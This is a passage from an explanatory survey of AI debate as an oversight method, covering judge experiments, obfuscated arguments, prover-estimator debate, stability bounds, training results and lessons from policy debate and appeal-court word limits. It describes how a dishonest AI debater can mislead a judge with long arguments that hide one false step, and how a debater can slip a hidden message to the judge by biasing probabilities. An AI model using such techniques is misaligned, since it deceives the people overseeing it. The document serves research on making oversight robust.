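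One judge was the same 70B model as the debaters, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, three for each question, except the figure for 20 checks, which comes from only 39. That condition doesn't include the 8B judge because it ran out of space for text.

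Two checks raised the 70B judge's wrong verdicts from six to thirty. Checking could do much more harm than good because, without it, the judge had 312 verdicts right and only six wrong. The smaller judge made 59 mistakes without checks and 68 with one, a difference that could easily be chance, but it made 83 with two.

The experimenter looked at the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. About 60% of these cases for the 70B judge began with the judge checking a true, or roughly true, statement by the honest debater and getting the answer "no". For example, the judge asked whether the description stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The description included the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it. The answer should have been "not addressed", and the "no" undermined the honest debater's case.

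In about 80% of its cases, the 8B judge had a different problem. It checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a sign that the debater was right overall. A debater who expands a true claim to gain the judge's trust is hoping for this mistake, but here the judge made it after choosing the claim on its own.

The perfect score with 20 checks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge with the original error rate of 1.9% would get through 39 debates without a mistake nearly half the time. Both models are also weak by late 2026 standards, and the experimenter suspected that the wrong "no" answers came mainly from a fault in the design.

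The experiment also tested checking a claim, which is different from expanding it. If the judge had asked the debaters to expand the claim about the penalty, the honest debater could have explained that it didn't matter whether there was a dispute. Expansion would also have let the honest debater point out that a true statement was irrelevant. The results give reason to doubt judges' ability to choose useful claims, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen once the debaters started arguing about those claims.

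A judge who doesn't know what to check can sometimes do better by tossing a coin. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 paper, a lawyer argues that the judge should release a suspect because two witnesses contradict each other. The judge has time to question only one of them. Suppose each witness has named Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday as the day of the crime, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The judge wants to release the suspect only if the days differ, but learns nothing about that from one witness's answer alone.

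If the lawyer chooses the witness, the best the judge can do is ask for one who didn't say Monday. The lawyer can wrongly get the suspect released if both witnesses said Tuesday or both said Wednesday, which is two of the nine combinations, or 22%.

The judge can instead have the lawyer report what each witness said, then toss a coin to decide which witness to question. A lawyer whose witnesses both said Tuesday must misreport at least one of them, and the judge catches a single false report half the time. The three combinations in which the witnesses agree each lead to a wrong release half the time, so the error falls to 1.5 out of nine, or 17%.

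Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) explain in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* that the random check gets the speaker to provide more information than the listener verifies. The lawyer has to commit to both reports without knowing which one the judge will test. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that randomness doesn't help the listener when speakers choose which evidence to show without first making such a report.

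No rule can do better than the coin in the witness example. Three lawyers might all report "Monday and Tuesday" when only the first is telling the truth. The second lawyer's witnesses both said Monday, and the third's both said Tuesday. Questioning the first witness would not expose the second lawyer, and questioning the second witness would not expose the third. The judge can avoid accepting a liar only by rejecting the truthful lawyer as well. Under any rule, then, the chances of error in the three cases add up to at least 1, which Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Applying it to all three pairs of days gives a minimum of 1.5 errors in nine cases.

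The L-principle applies when the judge hears from only one side. A prosecutor who knew what both witnesses had said could point to the one the lawyer had misreported, and the judge would never be wrong. But a prosecutor who knew only that the witnesses had named the same day, and not which day, couldn't tell which report was false and would do no better than a coin flip.

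## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Like that prosecutor, a debater can be certain that the opponent's argument is wrong but unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often put honest ones in this position by using what they call obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long case for a false conclusion in which only one or a few steps are wrong. Neither debater can find those steps, so the dishonest one isn't concealing them.

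Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find undermine the hope that an honest debater always has a short path to victory. A short path leads to the error, but thousands of equally short paths may lead to true steps, and the honest debater can't tell which one leads to the error.

### A number that is hard to factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors.

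The honest debater says yes, reports the result of the test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no and makes two claims: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none above X. The dishonest debater chooses X so that both debaters think the two claims are about equally likely to be true.

At least one of the claims is false. If the honest debater could always tell which one, it could factor the number by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. It can't do that, so it has to guess. If the debaters look only for the smaller of the two factors, each guess has an even chance of being right. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and narrowing the range to a single number takes about a thousand rounds. Splitting the range worked in the debates about counting primes because the honest debater could count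 the primes in each half.

The honest debater can reply that one of the two claims must be false, because the proof about the test is sound. But the dishonest debater can reply that some step of the proof must be false, because there are no factors on either side of X. If the judge checks a step of the proof, it is correct. If the judge checks a small range of numbers, it almost certainly contains no factors, so that step is correct too.

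Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If the opponent can't find a mistake, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor means very little. They think practical arguments are harder to tell apart, and point out that people have believed some faulty proofs for years.

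### Spreading one false step over many claims

Barnes and Christiano also give a method in formal logic for making the error as hard to find as the dishonest debater likes. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false statement F. They pick a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true, then claim that A is true and that A implies F.

In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Here F is false, so if A is true, the "if" claim is wrong, and if A is false, the claim "A" is wrong. Exactly one of the two claims is wrong, and nobody knows which.

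The dishonest debater can defend each claim by splitting it again, using new statements B and C that also have a 50% chance of being true. This gives four claims, and exactly one of them is false.

| A | Other statement | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| True | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| True | C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

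Each row has a 25% chance. Every further round doubles the number of claims without adding another false one, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims and twenty produce about a million.

In the looser English version, the dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and would have about a 50% chance of being true if that answer were wrong. The claim has to give the answer real support and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have assumed so many false things that they can support almost any conclusion.

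If one step in *m* is false and the judge checks *k* steps at random, the chance of finding the false one is

*k*/*m*.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. To have a 90% chance, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

A designer could try to deter obfuscation with a very large penalty for getting caught, but the judge's mistakes would impose it on honest debaters too. Suppose the judge checks one step of a 1,000-step argument and misjudges steps 1% of the time. An honest debater would lose 1.0% of debates and a dishonest one about 1.1%, so the penalty would fall on both almost equally often.

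Random checks work much better if the argument is short or, like the computations that suit the rewinding method, can survive many errors.

Barnes and Christiano say they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the errors except by reading every claim. But they didn't systematically test whether other experts could find them, so it is unclear how often these arguments would defeat an expert who hadn't seen them before.

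### Why judges can't just distrust long arguments

The honest arguments for the same physics puzzles were also long and depended on every step, so a judge who rejected all such arguments would reject the honest ones too. The two trees with about thirty claims were less than half expanded, so the finished versions would have had more than sixty.

Suppose an honest argument has sixty claims and all of them have to be true. The dishonest debater doesn't need to find a false one. They can say that each claim has a 96% chance of being true, which sounds generous but gives the whole argument only a

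0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 9%

chance of being right. In these trees, the largest disagreement about a claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%. Barnes and Christiano say that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of such a claim for the honest debater to win, which they think is probably unreasonable. Even 99% confidence in each of sixty independent claims gives only 55% confidence in all of them.

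A reader suggested the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach makes a problem messy and another makes it simple, but be unable to prove it to a layperson.

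This makes it hard to set a good word or claim limit. A limit of thirty claims keeps out a false argument with 1,000 claims, but also an honest one with sixty, while a limit of 1,000 allows both. Expanding one claim at a time keeps the transcript short, but the judge will nearly always end up looking at a true claim, whichever side wrote the argument. The theoretical results in which a judge needs to check only a few bits assume that the honest debater can find the error.

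Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may still let people check arguments too large for them to understand unaided. But unless the debaters can reliably find the flaws, those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

### Making the author find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true.

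1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the main claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on each other.
4. The rules compare these with his earlier probability. If he gave the claim 30% but his probabilities for the parts imply 50%, Alice gains 0.2 points on average if she said "too low" and loses 0.2 if she said "too high".
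5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the rules compare Bob's probability with the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate supports her answer, and later rounds count for more than earlier ones.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten parts. Both debaters know that exactly one part is false, but not which. Bob gives the main claim a 0% chance and each part 90%, and says that exactly one part is false. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She then picks a part for the judge and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is

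0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives her an average of zero. Under the earlier rules, Bob needed to find the false part to win, whereas now Alice needs to know something about the parts that Bob doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing a large code change. A reviewer may struggle to find a bug but can often say where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the author supplies enough tests, the code will probably work even if no single test is convincing. If the code is so tangled that nobody can tell where it fails, the reviewer can give it low probabilities, and the author can't show that any of them is wrong.

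This requires Alice and Bob to know roughly the same things. If Alice knew which of the ten parts was false, she could pick any other part, say that 90% was too low and gain 0.1 every time. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the method. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were much stronger than Bob or very different from him.

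The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists for any fixed Alice, but not how to train him. The procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that need a debate. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, and Bob's strategy may have to change whenever Alice's does.

The method also needs a claim limit. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in a round, because he has to consider every combination of true and false parts. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the number of parts stays small no matter how large the question is.

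### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The same rules can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all ten parts are true and her conclusion needs all of them. A dishonest Bob can give the main claim a probability of 0% and each part 90%. He is wrong about the main claim by 100 points but about each part by only 10, so Alice gains 0.1 when the judge confirms one. If she has to split that part into ten more, Bob can give each of those 99%, and her gain falls to 0.01. After five rounds it is 0.00001.

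Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose someone randomly changes the answers to the parts, with at most a probability *ε* of changing any one of them. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is never more than

*ρ* × *ε*.

If *ρ* is small, the conclusion can still hold despite some mistakes, but if it is large, small doubts about the parts can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

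Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, but if only 50 do, one would be enough. The table compares these arguments with a proof that needs all 99 of its steps.

| Argument | False parts needed to overturn it | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 17 | 66 ÷ 17 ≈ 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 | 50 |
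| All 99 steps of a proof must be correct | 1 | 99 |

Repeatedly splitting a long proof in half doesn't solve the problem, because the doubts still grow by a factor of about the number of steps. Each split has a *ρ* of only 2, but a proof of about 1,000 steps needs ten splits, and ten factors of 2 multiply to 1,024.

An argument's length therefore matters less than how much depends on each step. An honest review of 99 studies can be stable, while an honest proof with 99 necessary steps is not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the method rejects true unstable arguments along with false ones, because it can't tell them apart. They suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with machine-checkable proofs and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

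Their first version defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

### Sampling instead of searching

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler rule for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob works out *ρ* from the structure of her argument. If *ρ* exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with more important parts more likely to be picked, and Alice has to defend it in the next round.

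Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim when most actually don't. At least 17 of her 66 must be false, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking one. He doesn't have to know which they are. If the debate lasts *d* rounds, his chance of reaching a falsehood that the judge can check is at least

1/*ρ*^*d*.

With a limit of *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, the chance of catching Alice in one debate is 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of catching her at least once. That is a lot, but far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion end points in a full argument with 99 parts at every split.

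The guarantee applies to each question separately, and Bob's method works whatever Alice does. The paper also proves that no method can do much better if it only asks people for verdicts and uses no knowledge of how they reach them. Over five rounds, such a method needs about 1,000 human judgements to be right 99% of the time if every split has a *ρ* of 4, and more than nine billion if every split has 99 necessary parts.

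### Whether honest arguments can be made stable

Barnes doesn't think that prover-estimator debate solves the original problem of telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. A designer can always stay safe by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. In a comment on the 2025 summary, Barnes understood the definition of stability to rule out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of *ρ* in each round, so it doesn't rule out these arguments, but verifying a long proof may take as much work as checking every step.

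Barnes was more optimistic about ordinary questions. The method for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might also have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Independent evidence can make an argument much more robust. If three checks are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If the conclusion needs all three to be right, that happens 73% of the time. In 2025, before the correction to the theorem, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence.

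But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. If three studies use the same faulty data, their agreement adds very little. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could recognise independent evidence, and how often debaters could find it in practice.

Barnes also gives the example of learning to translate a language without paired examples, where a compact, stable argument may not exist. A model might recognise a correct translation from patterns across millions of sentences, none of which is enough on its own to show that the translation is correct.

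Irving agreed that the question needs experiments and said that most later studies of debate had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. The answer matters for plans to use debate in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. The argument requires a method that avoids obfuscated arguments, and it relies on prover-estimator debate for this.

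### An attempt to train the debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with a version of prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. A prover took the claim that a particular answer was correct and split it into parts, and an estimator gave each part a probability. The prover then chose a part to continue with. At the end, a stronger model checked the remaining claim several times and took a majority vote.

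Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. Training ran for up to 100 steps. The estimator learned from the stronger model's verdicts after every step, while the prover learned only after every fifth. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The training mostly failed. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, so it had learned very little. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

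Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and say it isn't merely a matter of scale. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because the prover had at most twenty updates in 100 steps and the models were tiny by 2026 standards. An experiment on models that can't split a claim into relevant parts can't really test whether the scoring rules reward honest splits.

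The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and Guan and Hou didn't create arguments with hidden flaws. They don't think the result refutes prover-estimator debate. They recommend first training the estimator on a clean set of claims, and testing obfuscation only once the basic training works.

### Extra messages in a correct debate

A long debate can cause problems even when the right side wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can defend a correct answer while also passing the judge information the debate was not meant to convey. For example, a debater showing that a bridge is unsafe could choose true evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage.

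The mathematical analysis uses the 2023 debate protocol, not prover-estimator debate. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states probabilities and Bob can dispute them. The debaters use Alice's probability to draw the outcome of each step of the calculation at random. Both debaters estimate probabilities from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors.

Alice can use that tolerance to send a hidden yes-or-no message. She makes every probability slightly too high to send "yes" and slightly too low to send "no". If the calculation's result is no more sensitive than its individual steps, she can safely shift each probability by just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability that the calculation gives her answer.

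A single step reveals almost nothing about the message, just as one toss can't show that a coin lands heads 50.04% of the time. But the information grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until it covers the whole message. At the largest safe shift, a debate of several million steps could reveal a substantial part of the message. The result assumes that each outcome of every step has between a 1% and a 99% chance, because there is little room to shift the odds of a nearly certain step.

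Holland and colleagues mention shorter debates as a possible remedy but don't analyse them. They let Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps, so he can catch a small bias that always goes in the same direction. The window has to cover more than 256 steps to catch biases that were previously safe from challenge. Catching a bias half as large takes a window four times as long, which gives the judge more steps to check.

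## Letting each side write its whole case first

Expanding one claim at a time lets debaters argue about a case that nobody has written out in full. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post on obfuscated arguments suggested having both sides write out their cases first. Each debater would write a detailed argument in language the judge can follow, then read the opponent's. They would then debate by quoting short passages from each other's text. The commenter expected an honest debater to find either a contradiction or an unsupported statement in a dishonest case. If the honest debater called a quoted statement unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to reply with the sentences that support it.

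Barnes answered that this works and is close to how people might run debate in practice. But it works only if the whole argument is short enough for the debaters to write down in language the judge can follow.

### What a finished text adds

Writing the whole case first commits a debater to what it says. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater could keep switching between two meanings of "displacement". In a complete written case, the debater has either defined the word or left it undefined. If there is a definition, the honest debater can quote it next to a sentence that doesn't fit it. This doesn't require a saved copy of the opponent to question, so the format also suits human debaters.

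Quoting works much like expanding a claim, except that the author has written every level before learning what the opponent will attack. Suppose a case ends in about 1,000 basic statements, and every statement above them rests on four others. The honest debater disputes the conclusion, the dishonest debater quotes the four statements supporting it, the honest debater disputes one of those, and they continue until they reach a basic statement after five exchanges. If each exchange takes 200 words, the judge reads 1,000 words. At 60 words per statement, the full case has about 82,000 words, which would take nearly seven hours to read at 200 words a minute.

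This also makes flooding less useful, as long as the judge reads only the quoted passages. A dishonest debater can put 500 weak claims in the written case, but the opponent decides which to quote and will pick the worst. An honest debater's opponent will do the same, so if the case rests on many modest pieces of evidence, the judge won't see its strength unless the honest debater can quote them together in reply.

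An omission is also hard to expose by quoting the opponent. The argument about melting ice, for example, never mentioned that ice shrinks when it melts. The honest debater would have to quote their own case, so a designer should let debaters quote from both cases.

A model can also check a finished text automatically. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power to check every step, both debaters could write out their entire proofs and a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws. Suppose a 1,000-step case has one false step, and the model flags every false step and 1% of the true ones. The judge would then have to examine only about eleven steps. This would help against obfuscated arguments that are short enough to write down, but a model that imitates the judge may well miss the errors the judge would miss.

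### Why the format stays inside MA

Barnes described the format's limit using a complexity class called MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is a wizard who can work out anything but may lie. Arthur is an ordinary checker who can toss coins and must finish in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Merlin sends Arthur one written proof, which Arthur checks, perhaps testing some parts at random.

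A yes-or-no question is in MA if some proof convinces Arthur at least two-thirds of the time when the answer is yes, and he rejects every proof at least two-thirds of the time when the answer is no. He can repeat the check with new coin tosses to make mistakes rarer. For example, Merlin can show that RSA-2048 has a factor below some number X by writing the factor down, and Arthur can confirm it with one division.

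Debaters with a reasonable amount of time can only write texts of reasonable length, so Arthur, the judge, could read a whole text and check it himself. The opponent's quotations save him a lot of time, but they don't let him settle any question he couldn't settle by reading patiently.

In theory, expanding one claim at a time goes further and reaches all of PSPACE. Suppose Alice says she can always win a board game that lasts 40 turns, 20 for each player, and her opponent has 30 possible moves each turn. A complete written plan needs an answer to every sequence of opposing moves, of which there are

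30²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹.

The debaters can instead play one game of 40 moves. Computer scientists generally believe that some PSPACE problems are outside MA, although nobody has proved it.

In practice, writing the whole case first may lose much less than this suggests. Alice can win the 40-move game only if she knows the right moves, and a debater with limited computing power may not know them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only a reasonable amount of time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA anyway. The prover-estimator rules are meant to do better for arguments that survive a few mistakes.

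Many useful arguments are also short enough to write in full. At 60 words per claim, the physics arguments with more than sixty claims would take about 4,000 words each, and an argument with 1,000 steps would take 60,000, which a language model can still write easily. A million steps would take 60 million words, and an argument with 10¹⁰⁰ steps would be impossible to write.

### Banning new arguments

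Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now works on AI debate, restated the MA limit in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026). Human debaters must make their whole argument in their opening speeches, while theoretical work on AI debate is largely about exploring arguments too large to list. Elasky expects this to surprise many people who have debated, and he accepted it only recently himself.

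For debates in free text, Elasky suggests requiring each side to present its whole case at the start. After that, debaters could make a new argument only in direct response to something new. This would stop critics from saving their best attack for the last turn, when nobody can answer it. The designer would prompt or train the judge to enforce the rule.

Suppose Alice's written case says that a bridge is safe because its four bolts are sound. Bob ignores the bolts in his first reply, then says in his last reply that one is cracked. The judge should disregard that claim, because Bob could have raised it earlier. But if Alice cites a new inspection report in her second turn, Bob may attack the report in his last reply.

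A judge who reads only quotations may not know whether an argument is new. The designer could require a debater accused of raising a new argument to quote the passage where it first appeared. But debaters would then have a reason to include one vague sentence on every possible topic in their written cases, and later present a detailed argument as a development of that sentence.

The rule can also exclude a true objection. If Bob is honest and notices the cracked bolt only on his third reading, the judge has to ignore a real danger. That may be acceptable in training, where debaters learn from the rule to look for flaws early. But when someone is deciding whether to open the bridge, it would be better to allow the late objection and give Alice another turn.

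Elasky also suggests having both sides write each turn without seeing what the other is writing. Neither side would then gain information by going second. But both could still hold back their best arguments until the end, so this would also require the ban on new arguments.

### Policy debate

American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and colleges, already works roughly like this. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, whose author debated in high school, describes two speakers on each side, who each give one opening speech, called a constructive, and one rebuttal. Each speaker also questions an opponent and answers questions from one.

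| Part of the debate | High school | College |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four opening speeches | 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Each of four cross-examinations | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Each of four rebuttals | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Speakers can't introduce new arguments in the rebuttals. The side defending the proposition speaks first and last, and judges know to ignore anything new in its final speech. In return, its first rebuttal is very hard. In high school debates, it has five minutes to answer an eight-minute opening speech and a five-minute rebuttal.

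Many speakers respond to the time limit by talking at about 300 words a minute. At that speed, an eight-minute speech has 2,400 words, twice as many as at a more ordinary 150 words a minute, so the limit does little to restrict how much they say. Hobbhahn (2020), a former debater, describes how judges have to summarize a very fast seven-minute speech in writing, even though writing is slower than speaking. Listeners also can't interrupt when something is unclear, so speakers have to guess what listeners would have asked. An AI that writes its whole case before seeing any objections has to make the same kind of guess.

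The post asks whether models with a token limit would start debating in an efficient but inhuman style, and whether designers would want them to. A human judge could need more time to understand a text like that than a plain one twice as long.

David Africa, who won a major international tournament in a different style of debating and later chaired its final as a judge, replied that we can learn more from human formats about how debate fails than about its potential. Debaters learn to do what judges reward, such as talking very fast or misusing phrases like "structural reasons". Africa reports that something similar seems to happen in AI experiments. Training an AI to argue like an aggressive competitor might also give it bad habits outside the debate. Extra roles and rules make a format harder to analyse, and may reduce the benefits of training a model against copies of itself.

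Elasky mostly agreed. In Elasky's view, the formats under the most competitive pressure have become games with hardly any fixed rules except two sides, set speech times and a topic announced in advance that debaters often don't discuss.

The post accepted that arguments in policy debate are often ridiculous, but presented this as a reason to study the rules. Debaters have exploited the rules for decades and organisers have refined them in response, while AI debate is just starting to run into similar problems. The post suggested testing such rules against a simpler format.

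These are three former debaters' impressions, not measurements, but they agree on how competition changes a format. A timekeeper can enforce a time limit without understanding the speech, but a judge enforcing relevance or the ban on new arguments has to interpret what the debaters mean, and debaters can learn to exploit that. For AI debate, this suggests relying where possible on rules that a program can check, such as a length limit or a requirement that quotations be accurate. Policy debate is a useful source of rules to test, but its popularity among debaters is little evidence that it helps judges find the truth.

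### Word limits in appeal courts

US federal appeal courts are closer to the reader's proposal because each side presents its case in writing. The appellant, who is challenging a lower court's decision, files an opening brief. The other side files an answer, and the appellant can then file a reply of up to half the length. The judges may also hold a hearing.

The courts used to limit briefs by pages. Computers let lawyers fit so many more words on a page that the limit became "virtually meaningless", according to a 1998 committee note quoted in Duane Morris' *A Few Words About Word Limits*. The committee replaced the 50-page limit with a 14,000-word limit, or 280 words a page.

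In 2014, the rules committee proposed cutting this limit to 12,500 words, after a study of older briefs found an average closer to 250 words a page. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who had served on the committee in 1998, recalled that the original figure came from the length of Supreme Court briefs and an earlier rule in his own court, not from a miscalculation. The compromise assumed 260 words a page, and from December 2016 Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32 limited main briefs to 13,000 words and replies to 6,500 (First Circuit, 2016).

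The judges complained about reading time. According to Valley News' *A Move to Make Legal Briefs Briefer* (2016), the New York Times calculated that a federal appeals judge might have to read 42 million words a year. At 200 words a minute, that is 3,500 hours, or nearly ten hours every day. Judge Mary Beck Briscoe wanted lawyers to leave out side issues and arguments unlikely to succeed.

Criminal, environmental and securities lawyers objected that legal issues and statutes were more complex than ever, according to the law firm Butler Snow (2016). The ABA Council of Appellate Lawyers said that the committee hadn't identified any problem with the existing limit. Four appeal courts, the Second, Seventh, Ninth and Federal Circuits, decided to keep allowing longer briefs, according to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2016).

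*The proposed change to the length of federal appellate briefs*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives what may be the best argument against the cut. Lawyers often can't tell beforehand which arguments a judge will find weak, and the judge knows only after reading them. So lawyers with less room may not drop their weakest arguments, even though judges assume they will.

An honest AI debater faces the same uncertainty when it writes its case before the opponent replies. If it has to leave out three steps, it may leave out the one the judge will need. A ban on new arguments then prevents it from adding that step later. A designer who wants that ban should therefore allow a long written case, especially since the judge doesn't have to read all of it.

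### Whether longer briefs win

Judges often warn lawyers that long briefs lose. Alex Kozinski, a former chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, wrote that a lot of words make judges think "LOSER, LOSER". Sisk and Heise (2015), in *"Too Many Notes"?*, tested the warning on civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided from 2010 to 2013.

They drew random samples of published and unpublished decisions, in proportion to how common each was, and included only cases with lawyers on both sides. They compared the length of the opening briefs with how each judge voted, counting a vote to overturn any part of the lower court's decision as a win for the appellant. Of the 816 votes in the sample, 34.4% went to the appellant.

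Winning appellants wrote an average of 10,355 words and losing ones 8,776. The success rate didn't rise smoothly with length, but very short briefs did badly and fairly long ones did well.

| Length of appellant's brief | Votes for the appellant |
|---|---|
| Under 3,000 words | 0% |
| 10,001–11,000 words | Nearly 55% |
| 12,001–14,000 words | About 45% |
| All lengths | 34.4% |

The link remained after Sisk and Heise controlled for the type of case, the parties, the lawyers' experience and whether there was a hearing. For appellees, length made no clear difference. Winning appellees wrote 9,752 words on average, compared with 10,491 for losing ones.

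Sisk and Heise say it would be absurd to conclude that adding words wins appeals. They think the complexity of the case probably explains both results. A complicated case gives the lower court more chances to make a mistake, and the appellant's lawyer needs more words to explain it.

For example, suppose simple appeals have briefs of 8,000 words and succeed 20% of the time, while complex appeals have briefs of 11,000 words and succeed 50% of the time. Long briefs would then win two and a half times as often as short ones, even if the length of a brief never changed a judge's vote.

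Controlling for the type of case removes only part of this problem, because two contract disputes can differ greatly in complexity. Controlling for whether there was a hearing is also awkward, since judges decide whether to hold one after seeing the briefs. The 816 votes come from only about 270 appeals, because three judges usually vote on the same brief. Sisk and Heise adjusted for the same judge appearing in several cases, but that doesn't make three votes on one brief independent.

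Later evidence is mixed. Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, studied civil appeals in three courts and again found no evidence that short briefs are more persuasive. They call the evidence for long appellant briefs "provocative". Another study, quoted in Southern California Appellate News (2018), found no significant link between a brief's overall length and the outcome.

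These studies count against the idea that a long case is a sign of a weak one. They don't show whether longer briefs help judges decide correctly, because they measure which side won, not which side was right.

Sisk and Heise also argue that a lower limit would hurt appellants most, because appellants have to overcome judges' reluctance to overturn decisions. AI debates can have a similar imbalance, for instance when one side has to show that a program contains no back door. A designer can see the imbalance from the question, without knowing which side is honest, and could give the side with the harder task a longer written case.

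### More room on request

Courts can also make exceptions to their limits. The committee that lowered the limit in 2016 expected courts to allow longer briefs in complex cases, such as those where a party must explain an unusual amount of background. The Third Circuit's *Notice to Counsel* quotes that expectation but keeps an earlier order that discourages requests to exceed the limit.

That order, the Third Circuit's *Standing Order Regarding Motions to Exceed the Page Limitations* (2012), shows why. Lawyers were asking for extra length in about a quarter of appeals, and 71% of those requests were for more than 20% extra, which is 2,800 words beyond the usual 14,000. The court appointed a panel of three judges to decide the requests and said it would grant them only in extraordinary circumstances. Lawyers who didn't ask in advance risked having to rewrite their briefs.

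The Ninth Circuit (2026) still allows 14,000 words and discourages requests for more. Except in death penalty cases, a lawyer who wants more must show "diligence and extraordinary and compelling need", explain the reasons in detail and attach the longer brief. The court's advisory committee thinks most briefs over the limit could be shorter.

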